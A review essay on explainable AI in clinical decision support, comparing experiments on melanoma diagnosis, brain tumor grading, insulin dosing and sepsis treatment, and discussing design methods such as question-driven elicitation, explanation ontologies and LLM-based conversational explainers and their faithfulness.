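*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) makes the right comparison in an experiment with dermatologists. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) makes it with clinicians who adjust insulin doses. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with neurosurgeons by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024).

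| Task | Participants | Measure | No AI | AI alone | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling melanomas from moles | 76 dermatologists | Balanced accuracy | – | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Grading brain tumors on MRI scans | 35 neurosurgeons | Accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Adjusting insulin | 8 clinicians | Average error in the dose | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |

Only the dermatologists gained significantly in balanced accuracy from the explanation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that a doctor classifies correctly. Each dermatologist judged 16 images with the software's diagnosis, then the same images with its reasons as well. The software named features that dermatologists use to recognize melanoma and marked where it had found them.

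Each of the 16 images counts for 6.25 percentage points, so the average gain of 2.8 points is less than half an image per dermatologist. Performance improved for 34 of the dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Years of experience made no difference to the gain.

An earlier experiment by the same group found a smaller, non-significant gain. The software in that experiment listed every feature it had detected, including doubtful ones, whereas the new version showed only the feature detected with the highest confidence. Chanda and colleagues suspect the long list confused people. But they also used a more accurate model in the second experiment and stopped asking participants to rate their confidence and trust after each image, so the shorter explanation is only one possible reason for the larger gain.

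The neurosurgeons saw a saliency map over each of 25 scans. The prediction alone raised their accuracy by 5.2 points, and the map added 0.8, which could easily be chance. When a map led a surgeon to change a decision, the new decision was wrong 31% of the time. A saliency map marks the regions that influenced the model's prediction, but the surgeon has to guess what the model detected there. The dermatologists could check whether a known warning sign was present at a marked spot. That may be why their explanations helped more, although the two experiments also differ in almost every other respect.

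The eight clinicians in the insulin experiment set doses for 40 hospital patients, and He and colleagues compared these doses with those of three specialists. The explanation listed the ten items that had most influenced the software's recommended dose, such as recent blood sugar readings and earlier injections. With the explanation, the clinicians' doses were significantly closer to the specialists' than without any AI, but not significantly closer than with the recommended dose alone. Their confidence rose more clearly, from 7.2 out of 10 without AI to 7.8 with the recommended dose alone and 8.5 with the explanation.

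All three experiments share a weakness, which is that the explanations came last, when participants were judging cases they had already seen. Chanda and colleagues point to evidence that doctors recognize medical images poorly on a second viewing, and He's team left at least a week between rounds. Neither rules out that participants improved with practice.

The problem is greater in small studies that report large gains. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists raised their accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9% and read about 25% faster when they read 912 images a second time with Grad-CAM heatmaps. The radiologists might have been faster and more accurate on the second reading even without the heatmaps.

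### How strong the imaging evidence is

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which people, nearly all of them clinicians, evaluated explanations of medical images. The table shows how many studies measured each outcome directly and how many found a positive effect.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, as clinicians rated it | 22 | 20 (91%) |
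| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Protection against wrong AI output | 6 | 2 (33%) |

The success rate falls as the outcome moves from opinion toward safety. Even the 68% for decisions is generous, since one positive result the review cites is the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, and nearly all of that gain came from the prediction rather than the explanation.

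Most of the studies were also small, with a median of ten participants. Ud Din and colleagues judged only eight of the 51 to have a low risk of bias, partly because they penalized small samples. Several of these eight found no benefit. In one, the neurosurgery experiment, the benefit came from the prediction rather than the explanation. In another, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the explanations of breast cancer predictions became more detailed. In the only one conducted during routine emergency care, 45 physicians reading chest X-rays for COVID-19 pneumonia did not change their diagnoses when given predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps.

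The review mainly concludes that the kind of explanation matters. Heatmaps and similar methods, used in 37 of the studies, tend to raise ratings without improving decisions. Explanations that give examples or name medical concepts look better. The concept-based studies fit the dermatology result. In prostate imaging, for instance, ten radiologists rated heatmap-style methods poorly, while seven radiologists in another study did well with an interactive explanation that named recognizable features of the scan.

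The case for examples is weaker than it appears. The best-designed experiment compared counterfactual images with two heatmap methods among 118 people who were not medical experts, and the counterfactuals' advantage was in ratings such as trust and satisfaction. Two smaller experiments measured decisions. In one, 16 clinicians who saw similar past cases improved from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, 10 clinicians did better with arguments for and against a diagnosis than with a single prediction. Both experiments came from the same research group, and neither was large enough to be conclusive.

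Explanations may not protect people from the AI's mistakes. In a 2023 mammography experiment that Ud Din's team describe but did not count, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heatmaps did not reduce overreliance, whether they appeared alone or with numerical details.

### Changing the explanation but not the advice

Most of these experiments compare showing an explanation with showing none. He and colleagues also tested bad explanations. For ten patients, they kept the software's recommended doses but shuffled the reasons, pairing each factor with another factor's effect. Specialists confirmed that the shuffled explanations made no medical sense. The clinicians did not know about the change.

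Shuffling the reasons shrank the AI's benefit and in some cases reversed it, and junior clinicians were affected most. This is good evidence that clinicians read the reasons and respond to their content. But the researchers measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence, so part of the drop may reflect doctors sensibly becoming less confident when the reasons looked odd.

The experiment's supposedly good explanations may not have been faithful to the model. The first version of the explanation method sometimes gave reasons that doctors considered wrong. In one case, it reported that a decrease in a patient's insulin followed by a rise in his blood sugar had lowered the next recommended dose. He et al. added medical rules that made the method report the opposite. With several such rules, the overlap between the method's top ten reasons and the experts' rose from 58.6%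 to 80.6%. But if the model really had lowered the dose because of that combination, the corrected explanation would hide a fault that a doctor ought to know about. The shuffled reasons were both implausible and unfaithful, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two properties.

In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept an AI's reasons the same and varied their arrangement. Twenty-two general practitioners diagnosed lung conditions with a conversational AI that presented its reasoning as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The researchers also varied how often the AI's diagnoses were wrong.

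| Format | Correct diagnoses | Time per case | Workload (lower is better) | Trust (1–5) | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 seconds | 6.9 | 4.1 | 5 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 seconds | 8.4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 seconds | 7.3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 seconds | 7.9 | 4.2 | 8 |

The format did not significantly affect accuracy, but it did affect time, workload and trust. Highlighted text was the most popular and most trusted format, and those who preferred it said they were used to it from other chatbots. The tree was less work than highlighted text. The table was quick to use but the least trusted. Four participants could not choose a favorite.

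Every format was above 95%, which left little room for any of them to improve diagnoses. The physicians had only three answers to choose from and read the case before they saw the AI's suggestion. With the reliable AI, the decision tree was the fastest of the four formats, at 79 seconds per case. With the less reliable AI, physicians needed more time and the decision tree lost its advantage, taking 107 seconds compared with 91 for the table.

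Language models can also explain an existing chart in words. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports a preregistered online experiment, run in August 2026, in which 128 people viewed seven displays, including SHAP charts and heatmaps. Participants saw each display once on its own and once with an explanation by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the explanations raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" by 0.35 points and trust in the prediction by 0.26. People with the least experience of such displays gained most.

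Truss and colleagues did not test participants' understanding or measure their decisions. People are poor judges of their own understanding. In one of the better studies in Ud Din's review, 27 ophthalmologists tended to overestimate how well they understood six kinds of AI output.

The wording may also have raised trust directly. The researchers had told the language model to mention any accuracy improvements from the original studies, so the explanation of a heatmap for faulty circuit boards ended with the statement that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This is a reason to trust heatmaps in general, but it does not help anyone judge whether the prediction about a particular board is right.

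### One recommendation or several options in sepsis care

The reasoning cues study found that merely mentioning a treatment could change what physicians considered, but it did not measure the quality of their plans. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, measured plan quality with the same software in a preregistered experiment on 228 American critical care physicians.

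The software uses the records of the 100 most similar patients to calculate the death rate under each of 12 treatments. The treatments form a grid, each combining a decision about fluids with one about vasopressors. The software recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate.

The researchers first estimated how good the recommendations were, using the records of 6,928 patients that the model had not seen. They gave more weight to patients whose doctors had done what the software would have recommended, and scored survival as 15 points and death as minus 15. Following the software would have scored about 3 points better than the doctors' own decisions.

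The software did worse when the plausible treatments differed widely (1.4 points below the doctors) or when many organ systems were abnormal (3 points below). Neither deficit was distinguishable from zero, but in both groups the software's performance relative to the doctors was significantly worse than for the other patients. The software was least dependable in the complex cases, which were the ones clinicians had said they wanted help with.

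The researchers wrote six complex cases based on real patients. Five experienced critical care physicians rated each of the 14 to 16 possible treatments from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the software's output. Any treatment with the top score for that patient counted as optimal. Each participant received advice in one of three randomly assigned formats and judged one randomly chosen case without AI.

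| Format | What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended treatment | The treatment with the lowest predicted death rate | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | Two or three treatments with low predicted death rates | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | One to three treatments with the highest predicted death rates | 42.9% | 43.2% |
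| No AI | The case alone | 47.1% | – |

None of the formats differed significantly from unaided care. The single recommendation came closest, with odds of an optimal choice 1.69 times as high as without AI. That difference was significant on its own but not after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077). The only clear difference was that physicians did better with a recommended treatment than with options to avoid.

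Sivaraman and colleagues originally planned to analyze the full seven-point ratings. They made the share of optimal choices their main analysis instead because it is easier to interpret, and they report both. The planned analysis shows the same pattern with smaller differences, so it gives the more cautious estimate. In that analysis, the recommendation only narrowly beats the options to avoid (p = 0.049), and its odds advantage over unaided care shrinks from 1.69 to 1.22.

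The most surprising result is that physicians who saw a recommendation that was usually not optimal did much better than the recommendation itself (56.3% versus 31.8%). They did not do so by ignoring it. They chose the recommended treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good advice.

Sivaraman and colleagues think that many physicians adapted the advice. A plan is adjacent to the recommended one on the grid if it differs by one step in either fluids or vasopressors, but not both. For example, a physician might accept the advice to withhold fluids but keep a vasopressor running. The share of physicians who chose an adjacent plan rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the advice was poor and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good. With poor advice, adjacent plans were also far more likely to be optimal than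 plans further away.

The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the main result. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data. The rise with poor advice was not significant on its own (p = 0.09), and much of the contrast comes from the cases with good advice. With only six patients, the success of adjacent plans depends on where the best treatments happened to lie on six grids. If the best treatment had been at the opposite corner from the recommendation, a small adjustment would not have reached it.

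The physicians' comments give some support to the idea that a recommendation made them think. Seven wrote that the AI had led them to look at the case more carefully, and five of them had received the single recommendation. One said that it "made me spend more time thinking about the patient." Participants who saw several options were more likely to complain of confusion. One wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Of those who saw options to avoid, 23 said they would rather be shown what to do.

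### Designs that leave the reasoning to the clinician

Sivaraman's experiment varied the form of the advice but not the explanation. All three formats used the same model and the same set of similar patients, and the recommendation came with a short note on its source. No version omitted the reasons, so the results cannot show whether reasons help.

Some clinicians, including one of the Bristol doctors, dislike software that tells them what to do. Some researchers expect people to rely on AI less blindly if it offers material for their own reasoning instead of an answer. The options to consider and the options to avoid were two ways of offering such material, but neither worked as hoped.

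Physicians who saw a list of options to consider chose a listed treatment 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for unaided physicians, but they were no better at telling good lists from bad ones. Most warnings about treatments to avoid concerned plans that few physicians would have chosen anyway. When a warning wrongly covered a good treatment, the share of physicians who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. A format that leaves the final choice open can still steer people, and it gives them more to read.

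In this experiment the recommendation also led physicians to choose poor treatments they would otherwise have avoided, and nobody has tested these formats on straightforward sepsis cases, so the results do not justify giving a single recommendation in every system. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the recommendation first and the alternatives on request. This design is reasonable to try and resembles the layered screens from the co-design projects, but they did not test it.

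A design team can reuse this study's method more safely than its result. The researchers deliberately chose cases in which the AI was often wrong, compared every format with unaided physicians, and calculated how well physicians would have done by always following the AI's recommendations. Without that last figure, they would have seen that the recommendation did not significantly beat unaided care, but they might have missed that physicians were doing better than the AI's recommendations alone.

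### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between experiments follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that there are only two possible answers, as with a lesion that is either malignant or benign. Advice can then change the number of correct decisions in only two ways:

change in correct decisions = W × p − R × q

W is the number of cases where the doctor alone would be wrong and the AI is right, and p is the share of those cases where she switches to the AI's answer. R is the number of cases where she alone would be right and the AI is wrong, and q is the share of those cases where she switches to the AI's answer.

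In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists each classified 24 lesions before and after seeing the AI's advice. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the dermatologist switched to the AI's answer in 139 of them (10%). In 569 cases the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist switched in 82 of them (14%). The net gain was 57 correct decisions out of 5,352, which matches the gain of about one percentage point that Küper and colleagues report.

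An explanation can change how often people switch, but not W or R. A good one would raise p and lower q, while one that merely makes the AI more convincing raises both. If both shares rose to 30% in this example, the dermatologists would make about 245 more correct decisions than they would working alone. If the AI had instead been wrong in 1,384 of these cases and right in 569, they would make about 245 fewer with the same explanation. The same explanation can therefore appear helpful or harmful depending on which predictions the researchers choose to show. Several imaging studies in Ud Din's review found this split, with better decisions when the AI was right and worse ones when it was wrong. Panigutti's team showed only correct predictions, so they could not have found any harm.

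Task difficulty affects the formula through W. Chu's physicians were right more than 95% of the time, so they had few mistakes left to correct, whatever the format. The unaided sepsis physicians chose an optimal treatment less than half the time. With 14 or more treatments to choose from, the doctor and the AI can also both be wrong at first and the doctor can still end up right, which the formula does not allow for. This is what Sivaraman's team mean by adapting advice, and an experiment with two possible answers could not detect it.

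The effects of expertise are mixed. In the insulin experiment, accuracy improved significantly for clinicians with one to three years of experience and hardly at all for the others. The junior clinicians had more errors to correct, but the shuffled reasons also hurt them most. Küper's more experienced dermatologists followed the AI less, which protects them from its errors but also makes them miss its corrections. Among the ten clinicians in Pavia, by contrast, those with more experience agreed with the AI more often, while the three who said they were familiar with AI agreed with it least. Ten people are too few to say why, but years of practice may matter less than knowledge of the particular task or of AI.

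Most of these decisions had no consequences for a patient. In the sepsis experiment, half the decisions took less than two minutes, with the relevant facts on one page and no interruptions. The dermatologists judged only lesions that had been suspicious enough for a biopsy, and half of these were melanomas. Most lesions in a clinic are harmless, so doctors there have far more chances to be misled by a false alarm.

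Experiments in real care are rare, and their results conflict. The emergency physicians ignored an accurate model with heatmaps, but in another study that Ud Din's team reviewed, software that explained its readings in real time significantly improved the grading of narrowed neck arteries at three centers. Almost none of the imaging studies followed patients to see whether they did better. The sepsis researchers did not measure patient outcomes either. They judged decisions by the opinions of five experts, and for some of the six patients, the experts did not think any treatment was very likely to help.

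## Methods for choosing what an explanation contains

The experiments in the previous section tested explanations that somebody had already chosen. A design team has to choose from hundreds of explanation algorithms, usually before anyone has used the software. Familiar methods have an advantage. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) reports one data scientist's remark that all anyone talks about is LIME and SHAP.

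Liao had led the work on the XAI Question Bank, and this group at IBM proposed starting from users' questions instead. They developed the process in workshops with 11 designers, data scientists and explanation researchers, revised it after feedback from ten more practitioners, and tried it in two projects. It has four steps:

1. Elicit questions. The team settles with users what the AI will do, then asks what it would have to answer to be useful, effective and trustworthy. For each question, the team also asks why the user wants to know and what a good answer would look like.
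2. Analyze the questions. The team groups them into categories and decides which categories matter most. It separately sorts the users' reasons into a short list of requirements.
3. Match the questions to techniques. Designers and engineers choose a technique for each important category that can answer the question and works with the model.
4. Design and test. The team checks a draft screen against the requirements, then revises the screen and the algorithms together.

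The process treats questions and reasons separately because people often ask the same question for different reasons.

### The hospital case

In 2020, a team was working with a large hospital on software that predicts a patient's risk of adverse events, such as an unplanned hospital stay. The software used a deep neural network trained mainly on claims to Medicare, the US public insurance program that mostly covers older people. The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses for 45 to 60 minutes each. Five worked at the hospital, and four were "sponsored users" from the technology company.

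In the first half of each interview, participants described how they assess patients' risks and prevent unplanned stays. They then imagined how an AI system could help and converged on software that points out high-risk patients and helps find suitable interventions. The researchers waited until then to ask what participants would want to know about it.

The nine participants asked 54 questions, between three and 12 each. They also made 37 comments about why they asked and what they expected from an answer. One sponsored user with extensive experience of AI asked 12 questions. She wanted to know why a patient was at risk, what she could change in the patient's care, and which medical conditions the patients in the training data had. She also wanted a "cheatsheet" on the method, so that she would know when to rely more on her own experience.

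The table shows the four categories that the team decided to address, and the content it chose for each.

| Category | Participants who asked | What they wanted to know | What the team chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 9 of 9 | The patient's main risk factors | Feature importance for the patient |
| How to be that | 6 of 9 | How to lower the risk | The Contrastive Explanation Method, a counterfactual algorithm |
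| Data | 5 of 9 | Whether the training patients resembled their own | Source, size and demographics of the data, and which common types of data were missing |
| Performance | 4 of 9 | Where the model works less well | How uncertain the model is about each prediction |

From the participants' reasons, the team derived five requirements. The explanations should help a user to:

- discover information about the patient that is not obvious;
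- determine the most actionable next steps;
- decide whether to spend more time on evaluating or managing the patient;
- assess how reliable a particular prediction is;
- feel more confident about using the system.

The last requirement is risky on its own. In several of the experiments on explanations, clinicians' confidence rose more clearly than their accuracy, so a team could meet this requirement with an explanation that makes wrong predictions more convincing. The reliability requirement is a partial safeguard, because an explanation that meets it should lower confidence in a doubtful prediction.

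The team ranked the categories by how many questions each contained. This is quick, but it can overlook rare questions that matter a great deal, as the household robot study showed. Liao and colleagues also suggest that a team can vote on the categories, weighing each one's value to users against how hard it is to deliver. But questions that no available technique can answer will score badly on feasibility, even if users care about them most.

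### From question to technique

Liao and colleagues wrote a guide to help with the matching step. For each category in the question bank, it lists the kinds of explanation that can answer the question and software that produces them. For a "why" question, the guide lists the patient's most influential features, rules that guarantee the prediction, or similar cases with the same prediction. The hospital team chose features because the participants had asked about "risk factors." The team used code from an earlier project rather than SHAP or LIME.

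The team answered questions about the data without an algorithm, by showing a few facts about the training data in a panel that opens when the user points at a label.

The answer to the performance questions is the weakest of the four. Participants asked, for example, "on what patient population might it work worse," and nobody asked for standard performance figures. The engineers doubted that general descriptions of the model's limitations would hold for new patients or be useful, so they displayed the model's uncertainty about each prediction instead. A clinician can use that figure to decide when to be cautious about one patient's prediction, but not to identify groups for whom the model does badly. A model can also report low uncertainty when it is wrong about patients unlike those in its training data. Measured error rates for particular groups would have come closer to answering the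 question.

The team was also limited to post-hoc methods because it had inherited a model selected for its performance. Elicitation can start before development. If clinicians say then that they need to see exactly how each finding changes the result, a team may choose a simpler model, even if it predicts slightly less well.

Liao and colleagues suggest that teams without access to users go through the question bank as a checklist and mark the questions that seem to apply. But in their second project, on software for analyzing crime data, users configured their own models, so they asked what data a model could handle and how to set it up. The bank has no categories for those questions, so a team with only the checklist would probably have missed them.

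### Advice that nobody could follow

The Contrastive Explanation Method searches for the features that would most alter a prediction if changed. In the first design, the screen listed the top "risk factors to eliminate" and how far the predicted risk would fall without each one.

The team compared this list with the requirement about actionable next steps and found two faults. The algorithm had not considered whether anybody could change a factor or what that would take, so its suggestions included a past visit to the emergency department and a history of mood disorders. The list also didn't include any guidance on how to change the factors that could be changed. One participant had warned in the interviews that an action had to be reasonable and that they couldn't be "calling everyone born in July."

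The engineers then stopped the algorithm from suggesting features that nobody can change. Data scientists and designers listed the features it suggested most often, and medical experts helped them link these to guidelines or resources where possible. "Pneumonia risk" now came with information about the vaccine and a link to order it, and "smoking" came with information about quitting and support programs.

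To see the effect of the constraint, suppose that a patient has a predicted risk of 40% and that the effects of different changes add up. The prediction would fall by 12 points without the emergency visit in the record, 8 without the mood disorder, 5 if the patient did not smoke, and 3 without the pneumonia risk. The first design would put the emergency visit at the top. The revised one would list only smoking and pneumonia risk, and a clinician could see that no action would lower the prediction below 32%.

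Even with the constraint, these points describe a model that learned associations from insurance claims, not benefits for the patient. A patient who stops smoking may keep the old diagnosis on record, so the prediction might not change even though quitting is good for them. The medical experts' links are therefore the more trustworthy part of the repair, because they rest on evidence about treatment rather than on the algorithm.

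Clinicians therefore cannot use the points to judge whether an intervention is worth the effort, as the team had hoped they could. It would be safer to show the factor and the link without the points.

Liao and colleagues describe the work only up to this revision. The company treated the final system and the last round of user research as proprietary, so there is no published evidence that the revised list was useful to clinicians.

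### Why so many asked how to lower the risk

In the 2020 interviews with IBM designers, only three of 170 user questions were about changed inputs. In the hospital case, at least seven of 54 questions (13%) were about how to lower the risk. Six of the nine participants asked such questions, and one of them asked two.

This is partly because the designers were recalling what users of many products had wanted to know, and few of those products let people test changes. Doctors and nurses, by contrast, work to prevent hospital stays. The interviews also led up to the subject, because participants had just explained how they prevent unplanned stays and had agreed that the software should help them choose interventions.

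How the team sorted the questions also matters. They put one participant's question, about what clinicians had done for similar patients who did well, in the "how to be that" category. That question is about treatment, and no change to the model's inputs can answer it.

The faulty list can be traced to this step. The team had put questions about care in a category about model outputs, so the guide led it to a counterfactual algorithm. A display of similar patients' treatments and outcomes, like the "true data" that intensive care physicians wanted in the reasoning cues study, would have better matched the question about similar patients. Such data can also mislead, but they are about treatment.

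### Adding medical knowledge

The hospital team added medical knowledge by hand, one link at a time. Another approach is to plan for outside knowledge from the start.

In computer science, an ontology is a machine-readable vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them. *Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) presents one for explanations. It connects each explanation to the recommendation it explains, the AI task that produced the recommendation, and the user. It also defines types of explanation by the components each must contain. A counterfactual explanation needs an altered input and the new recommendation that follows from it. A contrastive explanation needs the actual output, an alternative output, and the facts that would have led to the alternative. A developer who fills in these components has to state the comparison, which the usual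 SHAP chart leaves out.

The ontology has since grown from nine types of explanation to fifteen. Chari (2024), in *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems*, applies it to tasks including food recommendations and credit approval.

*Explanation Ontology in Action* (2020), a companion paper by the same group, gives instructions for using the ontology. Much like the question-driven process, they begin with a user study and a list of questions. The developer then assigns each question to a type of explanation, looks up that type's components, and plans where each component will come from, which may be a source other than the model.

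The group tried this on decision support for type 2 diabetes. After interviewing a panel of experts, it built a prototype and took clinicians through a complicated patient case. The prototype gave contrastive explanations for choosing between drugs and could show the guideline reasoning behind a suggested drug. One example question was what would happen if the patient also had a risk factor for cardiovascular disease. To answer, a system would combine this with the rest of the patient's record, consult the American Diabetes Association's guidelines, and recommend a suitable drug.

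This counterfactual avoids the hospital team's problem because its result is a treatment supported by a guideline rather than a lower score. But the researchers wrote the prototype's explanations in advance. The ontology specifies what an answer must contain, but someone still has to build software that finds it.

### A kidney prediction tied to guidelines

Chari, Acharya and colleagues (2023), in *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models*, built such software for one task. Their model predicts whether a person newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes will develop chronic kidney disease within a year. It uses the patient's age group, sex and past diagnoses, and SHAP lists the diagnoses that contributed most to the prediction. Another panel on the screen lists questions about the patient, the prediction and these diagnoses. If high blood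 pressure is among them, for example, one question is what can be done for patients who have it.

Some answers came from the patient's own data. Language models found the rest by searching the 2021 American Diabetes Association guidelines for sentences that seemed to fit. These early models selected existing text rather than writing their own, so they could choose the wrong passage but could not invent a recommendation.

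The models often chose the wrong passage. For 71 questions about diseases, the top answer was relevant about 47% of the time. Using medical vocabularies to filter out or rerank passages about unrelated conditions raised the relevant share of one model's top five answers from 38% to 42% but did not improve its top answer. The models did much better on questions about diabetes drugs, where the best model put a relevant passage first about 95% of the time. However, there were only six such questions, and guidelines mention drugs by name, which makes the right sentence easier to find.

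The full set was 175 questions about 20 high-risk patients. Four clinicians each looked at three of these patients on a prototype screen and thought aloud. All four saw value in connecting the predicted risk to the patient's other conditions and to the guidelines. One was surprised to learn of a link between celiac disease and abdominal pain in people with diabetes. Another wanted to know, "how does a skull fracture elevate CKD risk?" (CKD is chronic kidney disease.)

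No diabetes guideline is likely to answer that. The fracture may have affected the model's prediction by chance, or because it correlates with something missing from the model's data. Chari and colleagues note that the guidelines did not cover some of the factors the model had identified. In such cases, an accurate answer would say that nobody knows of a connection, but software that always returns its best-matching passages is poorly suited to saying so.

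Guideline passages also give different information from SHAP. A passage about high blood pressure tells a doctor how to treat it, but not why the model gave it so much weight. A screen that shows both should label them separately, or a doctor may mistake the guideline's reasoning for the model's.

Chari and colleagues sorted the clinicians' comments into 12 topics and concluded that their software addressed six. It did not highlight which risk factors a patient could change, which most of the clinicians had asked for, or suggest specific ways to lower the kidney risk. Two quite different projects therefore had trouble with the same request.

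### Letting users ask

Both approaches require a team to predict what users will ask. Software that answers questions as they arise would avoid this, and the ontology can help it choose the type of answer. *MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model turns a user's question into a structured form and identifies the type of explanation needed. The ontology then supplies a method for producing that type, and another language model puts the result into words.

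Errors accumulate from step to step. The structured form of the question scored about 59% on a measure that combines missing and superfluous elements, and the final text scored only 25% for faithfulness to the results it was supposed to convey. The 70% faithfulness reported in the paper's summary is for the SHAP values, before the language model rewrote anything.

In an example from the paper, a user asks about a 55-year-old man with a body mass index (BMI) of 18 for whom the model predicts diabetes. The answer gives two rules, which predict no diabetes for a BMI up to 32.25 and diabetes for a BMI above 37.05. The first rule applies to this man, so the explanation contradicts the prediction. The answer also doesn't mention that the training data came entirely from women. In a study with university students and researchers who work with AI, only a third of the responses to a statement of confidence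 in the system were neutral or positive.

*RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) adds retrieved documents to explanations. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicts whether a patient has diabetes, and LIME lists the features behind the prediction. A language model then searches a collection of medical texts and uses what it finds to rewrite the LIME list in plain language, make its own prediction with reasons, and answer the doctor's questions. It cites the documents, so a doctor can check its medical statements.

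The researchers tested only how accurate the predictions were. The random forest was right 75% of the time and the language model 71%. No clinician used the system, and nobody evaluated its answers to questions.

### Does the answer track the model?

*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to worry about those answers. It argues that people understand a system when they can act on it and anticipate the result, and that a fluent rationale may not let them do either.

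In their example, a clinic has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. It uses a simple score:

score = 1 (abnormal ECG) + 1 (raised troponin) + 0.5 (age over 65) − 1 (clear cause outside the heart)

Patients with a score of 2 points or more go to the cardiologist. A patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG has 1.5 points and has to wait. When the laboratory reports raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, the score rises to 2.5, and everyone in the clinic can see that a normal result would have left it at 1.5.

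The clinic then adds a chatbot, which recommends the cardiologist and gives sensible reasons. When a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin were normal, the chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture. Its reasons sound like the clinic's own, but no one can use them to work out what would change the recommendation.

The conversation is invented, so it does not show how often real chatbots behave this way. Pafla and colleagues do not claim that simple scores are always better. Their argument suggests testing an explanation by changing one input and checking whether the explanation matches what the model then does.

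The diabetes system is likely to fail this test on "what if" questions. If a doctor asks, for example, what the prediction would be with a blood sugar of 120 instead of 187, the language model receives the question along with the patient's data, the original prediction and the LIME list. The random forest could quickly calculate the answer, but the design that Mannocci and colleagues describe does not run it again, so the language model has to guess. The retrieved texts can support its statements about diabetes, but they contain nothing about this random forest.

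"Why" questions have a related problem. The system can display the language model's reasons for its own prediction, but only if that prediction matches the random forest's. This is meant to hold back misleading text, but two models can reach the same answer for different reasons.

The check is also a weak guard against errors. The two models agreed 82% of the time. Given their accuracy, both were right in about 64% of cases and both wrong in about 18%. When the models agree and the system displays the language model's reasons, the prediction is wrong about 22% of the time (18 out of 82), hardly better than the random forest's overall error rate of 25%. In these wrong cases, the doctor sees the incorrect prediction with a confident rationale and medical references.

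The paper's worked example shows how plausible such a rationale can be. For a 36-year-old woman with a blood sugar of 187, LIME gives most weight to blood sugar, followed by BMI and age. The language model also relies on blood sugar, and Mannocci and colleagues consider the two explanations consistent. But the language model reaches the correct prediction for the wrong reason. It compares 187 with the normal and prediabetic ranges for a fasting patient and concludes from this value alone that she has diabetes. In this dataset, the value comes from a test two hours after a sugary drink, for which the usual diabetes threshold is 200.

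### Keeping the language model away from the results

Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, use the language model only to interpret the user's question and choose from 20 functions, such as retrieving a prediction, calculating SHAP values or recalculating a prediction after a change. Separate software runs the function on the prediction model and displays the result in a fixed template. Because the language model never receives the result, it cannot misreport results, which the language model in SimXAI sometimes did. The design also keeps patients' records away from the company that runs the language model.

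This system would pass the test on "what if" questions, because the answer comes from the predictive model itself. However, it could still run the wrong function, or the right one for the wrong patient. On 343 test requests, the best language model made the correct choice 90% of the time. The one that the researchers used with participants was correct 87% of the time, but only 13% of the time when a request conflicted with the earlier conversation, because it tended to pick a likely interpretation instead of asking the user. When the user had not named a patient, two other language models sometimes chose patient 0 or patient 1 without saying so, which could leave a doctor reading a faithful explanation of the prediction for a different patient.

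Barbu and colleagues compared this chat system with a conventional dashboard. Both used the same heart disease model and explanation methods, and differed only in how users accessed the explanations. Ten people took part, but the researchers excluded half of the submissions as inadequate. The remaining five had health backgrounds, ranging from students to a radiotherapist, and used both systems.

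With both tools, all five participants found the patient's prediction and the effect of changing one feature. When they had to name the factor that contributed most to a patient's prediction, four of the five were right with the chat system. With the dashboard, all five named the factor that ranked highest across all patients, because the global and local rankings were next to each other on the screen. Two of them noticed the ambiguity.

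Five people are too few to show that chat is generally better. Still, both tools contained the right explanation, and people using the dashboard took away the wrong one. A designer can fix this by labeling the two rankings clearly or by showing the global one only on request.

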